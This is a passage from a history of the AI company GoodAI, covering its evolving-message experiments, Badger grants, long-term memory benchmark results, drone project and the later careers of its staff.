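Guttenberg next looked for learning methods in how ideas spread through a society. In *Bootstrapping of memetic from genetic evolution via inter-agent selection pressures* (2021), Guttenberg and Rosa studied whether messages passed between neural networks could evolve. They called messages that spread widely "memes", after Richard Dawkins's term for an idea copied from mind to mind.

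They placed 1,024 small networks on a 32 × 32 grid. At every step, each network received messages from its 24 nearest neighbours, picked one of the last 100 messages in its memory, and used it to produce a new message. A message consisted of 30 values, each either −1 or +1, so there were 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible messages. Dozens of identical messages would therefore be very unlikely to arise by chance.

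The networks also evolved, and those whose messages others picked more often had more offspring. From time to time, a network promoted one of its neighbours, usually one whose messages it had often picked. The promoted network copied itself onto a neighbouring square, with small random changes to about one in a thousand of its weights.

Guttenberg and Rosa counted the copies of each message, then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Each of these runs lasted 10,000 steps.

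| Version of the system | Most copies of any message | Messages that exceeded 40 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Full system (three runs) | 446 to 496 | 16 to 43 |
| No built-in bias towards copying | 454 | 4 |
| Identical networks that never change | 153 | 9 |
| Random promotion, different starting networks (two runs) | 21 to 81 | 0 to 1 |
| Random promotion, identical starting networks | 12 | 0 |
| Promotion by messages, but no mutation | 25 | 0 |
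| Different networks that never change | 6 | 0 |

A wide variety of successful messages appeared only when the networks could both mutate and influence which of their neighbours reproduced. The full system produced between 16 and 43 successful messages per run, so small differences between single runs mean little, but the gap between 16 and 0 or 1 is large. The researchers had built in a tendency for the networks to repeat the message they picked. Without it, messages still spread widely but there were few different ones, so the variety did not come from evolution alone.

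In a longer run of 300,000 steps, which took about six weeks, new messages kept replacing old ones. At one point a single message made up about 94% of the total, but it didn't stay dominant. Guttenberg and Rosa valued this turnover because they wanted a system that would keep producing new things instead of settling on one answer.

They also wanted the messages to help the networks learn. But when they gave the networks a second task, controlling a simulated two-legged walker, the messages neither helped nor harmed. The design made this likely, because the networks could not send each other information about how well they had walked, the task never changed, and success did not depend on cooperation. The experiment therefore leaves open whether evolving messages could help with a task that requires communication.

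Guttenberg also pursued endless novelty in Minecraft. In July 2021 he won the $1,000 prize in Evocraft, a contest for programs that keep creating new and increasingly complex things in the game. GoodAI reported that his program kept discovering new circuits made of redstone, the material players use for wiring. He compared evolution that rewards novelty with a method that deliberately combines existing parts into new circuits. The judging criteria included diversity, complexity and lifelike properties. One of the two runner-up teams included Mikolov, who had helped judge GoodAI's own competition in 2017.

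### Seminars and grants

GoodAI also paid outsiders to work on Badger's open problems. *Internal Badger Workshop* (GoodAI, 2020) describes the first Badger meeting, a three-day online workshop in spring 2020. Feyereisl and Rosa announced a $300,000 grant fund on 10 August 2020, at the start of a larger workshop (GoodAI, 2020). GoodAI had awarded more than $770,000, or 35 times the cash prizes of the General AI Challenge, by the time it gave computer hardware to TU Delft. Rosa had planned a third round of the Challenge on Badger, and the grants may have replaced it.

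GoodAI's *Badger Seminar Summer 2021 Summary* (2021) describes a five-day meeting of the company's researchers, grant recipients and other experts. Wendelin Böhmer, at TU Delft, studied how small network modules could pass messages to combine what they had learned.

### Who wrote what

The order of names on GoodAI's papers is a limited guide to who did what. The Badger paper lists Rosa first and Feyereisl last, with the other seven people in alphabetical order between them. Afanasjeva's second place therefore reflects her surname, and is not evidence that she did more of the research than Vítků, who comes eighth. Last place often goes to a senior researcher who guided the work, which would fit Feyereisl's part in the grants programme, but the paper doesn't describe any individual's contribution.

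According to a note on the ToyArchitecture paper, Vítků and Petr Dluhoš contributed equally. They are listed first among its 13 authors, and the list is not alphabetical, so they probably did the largest share of the work. Seven of the 13 also co-wrote the Badger paper, which was therefore largely the work of an existing team, joined by Guttenberg and Afanasjeva.

The 2016 framework helps to identify some of the people behind the School for AI, whom Rosa had not named. In it, Rosa and Feyereisl cited a forthcoming guide to building the school's lessons, by Andersson, Poliak and Martin Stránský. All three had also worked with Rosa and Feyereisl on GoodAI's plan for developing its agents.

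Guttenberg's contribution is the easiest to trace, since he was the sole author of the post on task codes and first author of the study of evolving messages. Guttenberg and Rosa thanked Feyereisl for comments on that study but did not list him as an author, which suggests that GoodAI did not add senior researchers' names automatically. The Badger paper lists GoodAI as one of Guttenberg's three affiliations, so he was already working with the company in December 2019 while holding posts elsewhere.

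## Who stayed, who left and what they did next

### Staff lists from 2022 and 2026

In April 2022, GoodAI, Google Research and the University of Chemistry and Technology in Prague held a workshop on collective intelligence at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. Nine people worked on it under GoodAI's name. Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and Poliak were among the organisers, and the other six were Guttenberg, Vítků, Šimánek, Joseph Davidson, David Castillo-Bolado and Isabeau Prémont-Schwarz. In July 2026, GoodAI's About page listed only Rosa, Afanasjeva, Vítků and Petr Hlubuček, leaving out seven of the nine.

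Some of the seven may still work at GoodAI. The company has around 30 staff, so the four people listed on its About page are unlikely to be everyone. Parts of the page are also out of date. Its history stops in February 2024, and it presents the game AI People as current work, although GoodAI closed the game in April 2025. But the entries for Vítků and Hlubuček mention Prometheus, a drone project GoodAI announced in November 2025, so someone probably revised the staff list in 2025 or 2026. Absence from the list suggests that a person had left by then, but doesn't prove it or show when they left.

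### From robot legs to a game

GoodAI's work changed a lot between the two lists. In April 2024 its profile at Welcome to the Jungle still listed research on general AI first among three areas, and included a promise not to be "distracted by narrow AI approaches or short-term commercialization". By May 2025, the profile listed language models and long-term memory first and no longer included the promise. The work had begun to change before the profile did, since GoodAI dates its work on large language models to November 2022.

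Poliak likewise moved from the EU robotics project VeriDream to a game built on language models. The German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2020) coordinated VeriDream's six partners. The start-up Magazino was to apply the project's methods in warehouses, while GoodAI and the Italian company Synesis were to spread them among smaller firms. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the methods came from two earlier projects, DREAM and RobDREAM.

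GoodAI's *Case study preview* (2021) describes a study with Sorbonne University on robotic legs in Space Engineers. The partners wanted a controller that could adapt quickly to a leg of any shape, with any number of joints. They used quality diversity algorithms, which look for a varied collection of good solutions instead of a single best one. A robot with many different gaits can switch to another when one stops working. These algorithms are also easy to speed up by running many copies at once. GoodAI's *AI in Games* (2022) also lists DLR and the engineering school ENSTA Paris as partners, and mentions plans to present the results at a European innovation summit that December.

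GoodAI was also developing a game in November 2022 whose characters would run on language models. It became AI People, a sandbox game in which players set up scenarios and the characters plan, talk and learn. Poliak joined the project in 2023 and has led it since, according to the later profile at Welcome to the Jungle. He had joined GoodAI in 2015 as a research scientist and programmer, and was one of the team leads on a sound analysis application for an industrial customer. He also coordinated the research team with Feyereisl, which is better evidence of Feyereisl's managerial role than the order of names on the Badger paper.

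Rosa announced the first public version of AI People on 19 September 2024. GoodAI closed it after about seven months "for an indefinite period", calling this a new phase of development. No headline on the company's blog up to August 2026 announces a reopening. Poliak's profile still listed him as the game's leader in May 2025, but his work after that is unclear.

### The long-term memory benchmark

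GoodAI's memory research started from a limit of language models. A model can read only a certain amount of text at once, called its context and measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). It has no access to earlier parts of a conversation that no longer fit. A long-term memory (LTM) system stores this older text outside the model and retrieves the parts that seem relevant.

In February 2024, GoodAI released a benchmark for testing such systems. *Beyond Prompts* (2024), by Castillo-Bolado, Davidson, Finlay Gray and Rosa, described it in a paper for NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference. The benchmark mixes all its tasks into a single long conversation, as a person might do with an assistant, whereas most benchmarks at the time asked a model one isolated question after another. For example, the tester asks the agent to put toothpaste on a shopping list, gives it a name to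 use, tells a joke, and returns to the shopping list thousands of words later, after several changes to the list. In another task, the agent has to add a quotation to its nth reply after the request, and many agents miscounted by one.

There were 11 kinds of task, each repeated three times with different details. Each kind was worth up to one point, so the maximum score was 11. The researchers also varied the memory span, which is how much of the conversation a single test is spread over. When the other tasks didn't take up enough space, the tester filled the gap with trivia.

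In GoodAI's own memory system, the agent wrote several search queries when a message arrived and used them to find related passages from earlier in the conversation. It also kept a scratchpad of notes, which always stayed in its context and which it could revise after every reply.

| Model | Context in tokens | Tasks in isolation | Span of 120,000 | Span of 200,000 | Span of 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
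| GPT-4 turbo | 128,000 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 turbo with LTM | 16,384 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 200,000 | 8.3 | 7.4 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus with LTM | 16,384 | 8.7 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8,000 | 8.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3 70B with LTM | 8,000 | 8.4 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,000,000 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 6.1 |

Castillo-Bolado and colleagues' scores only partly support their conclusion that models with a short context and a memory system did as well as models with a longer context, or better. GPT-4 turbo and Claude 3 Opus did better without the memory system at a span of 120,000 tokens, which fitted into their contexts. It helped them only at the two longer spans. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could process a million tokens at once, scored higher than every agent with a memory system at all three spans. Llama 3 gained most clearly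 from the memory system, without which it could retain almost nothing.

Smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, because most scores had a standard deviation of about one point and the researchers considered three repetitions too few to be very reliable. More repetitions would have been expensive, since all the runs together cost about $7,200. They also took 142 hours. The automatic marking also made mistakes. In a restaurant task, it sometimes failed to distinguish a dish the agent had discussed from one it had ordered.

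The benchmark tested memory more than gradual learning. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues postponed tests of whether learning one thing helps or harms an agent's performance on another. GoodAI had built the first round of the General AI Challenge around those two questions seven years earlier.

The company also put long-term memory into an open-source personal assistant called Charlie Mnemonic. Rosa (2024) listed the assistant among his main interests that March, along with AI People and Groundstation, a program for controlling drones.

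### The drone team

The drone work began in what Rosa called "a small and agile team" in June 2023. He presented it as a continuation of GoodAI's research on systems of many agents. Vítků, who joined the company as an AI researcher in 2015, said in his recruitment profile that he had always liked robotics and wanted to take part as soon as the idea came up. Hlubuček, his co-author on the Badger paper, works on the drones too.

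Their current project is Prometheus, which is meant to produce swarms of drones that can fly inside buildings without a pilot or GPS. GoodAI's *Prometheus* (2025) describes how four engineers built two working drones and a prototype charging dock in four months. GoodAI didn't name the four, so it's unclear whether Vítků and Hlubuček were among them. The drone maps its surroundings as it flies and locates itself on the map. A person gives it a goal in ordinary language, such as searching the second floor, and a language model decides what to do next. Other software handles the flying and avoids obstacles.

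In April 2026, GoodAI reported that a drone had flown into a building through a window, passed through smoke and narrow corridors, and come out. A person directed it with a few mouse clicks but did not pilot it. The company finished a second prototype in June.

In the development plan on *Prometheus*, the project's 2026 page, GoodAI describes a model in the cloud that controls one real drone, and several drones that work together only in simulation. Models on board every drone belong to the plan's last phase, so the page's opening claim that each drone carries its own AI model probably describes the goal. GoodAI also listed short flights, glass and heavy smoke as unsolved problems.

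GoodAI is turning the project into a separate business, GoodAI Swarm Robotics. In November 2025 it advertised for a founding chief executive who would raise money and find customers. The 2026 vacancies page lists a hardware engineer but no chief executive, so the company may have filled the post or dropped the idea. The company plans to start with rescue and industrial inspection, but is open to military uses that fit "European security and democratic values".

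### Where the others went

Havrda's departure is the only one in the group that GoodAI is known to have announced. On 3 February 2022, the company reported that he had left to become the Czech deputy minister for European affairs. He had worked on its policy research since 2016 and had recently helped draft UNESCO's agreement on the ethics of AI. The Czech Republic was about to take over the presidency of the Council of the European Union, and GoodAI expected him to work on climate, the environment and digital policy. A conference biography from about that time, *Marek Havrda*, confirms the appointment.

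Marek Havrda's OECD profile still listed his GoodAI title in April 2024, more than two years after he left. Staff lists can therefore include people who have left as well as omit people who are still there.

Millership moved from public relations into AI governance and then to the question of whether machines can be conscious. He returned from Prague to the United Kingdom and became the second employee of the Scottish AI Alliance, which promotes trustworthy AI, according to *Will Millership* by the Partnership for Research Into Sentient Machines (PRISM). He then led a team at the company Speech Graphics, according to the Alan Turing Institute. By March 2025, PRISM had chosen him as its next chief executive, and he has since taken up the post. His biography also calls him a former director of the General AI Challenge. Afanasjeva had that title when the Challenge began in 2017, so he probably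 took over from her.

Isabeau Prémont-Schwarz went into academic research. A profile at Mila, the AI research institute in Quebec, lists posts as assistant professor at Université Laval and adjunct professor at McGill University, but gives no starting dates. Some of Prémont-Schwarz's academic work is close to GoodAI's old interest in gradual learning. In one study, an agent moves around a maze in which the goal changes but the walls do not. The agent keeps a fixed description of the maze and relearns only where the reward is. It did almost perfectly after every change of goal, while the performance of a comparable agent that had to learn its own description collapsed each time. The first agent had an advantage, because the researchers worked out its description from a complete map of the maze.

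Guttenberg's case is less clear. An undated copy of the Cross Labs website, *Radically Reimagining*, lists him as a research associate. Olaf Witkowski, who also took part in the 2022 workshop, directs Cross Labs, a research group. But the copy is not on the group's own site, and Guttenberg had combined GoodAI with other posts before, so he could have held this one while still working for the company.

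Davidson and Castillo-Bolado were at GoodAI in September 2024, according to the benchmark paper. They thank their "colleagues" Feyereisl and Poliak for comments in it, so Feyereisl was evidently still there too. All three may have left before GoodAI last revised its staff list. No later post is known for Feyereisl or Castillo-Bolado.

Andersson may have left much earlier. He co-wrote the Badger paper in December 2019 but was not one of the nine people from GoodAI at the 2022 workshop. His absence is weak evidence, because Hlubuček was also absent and was still on GoodAI's staff list in 2026.
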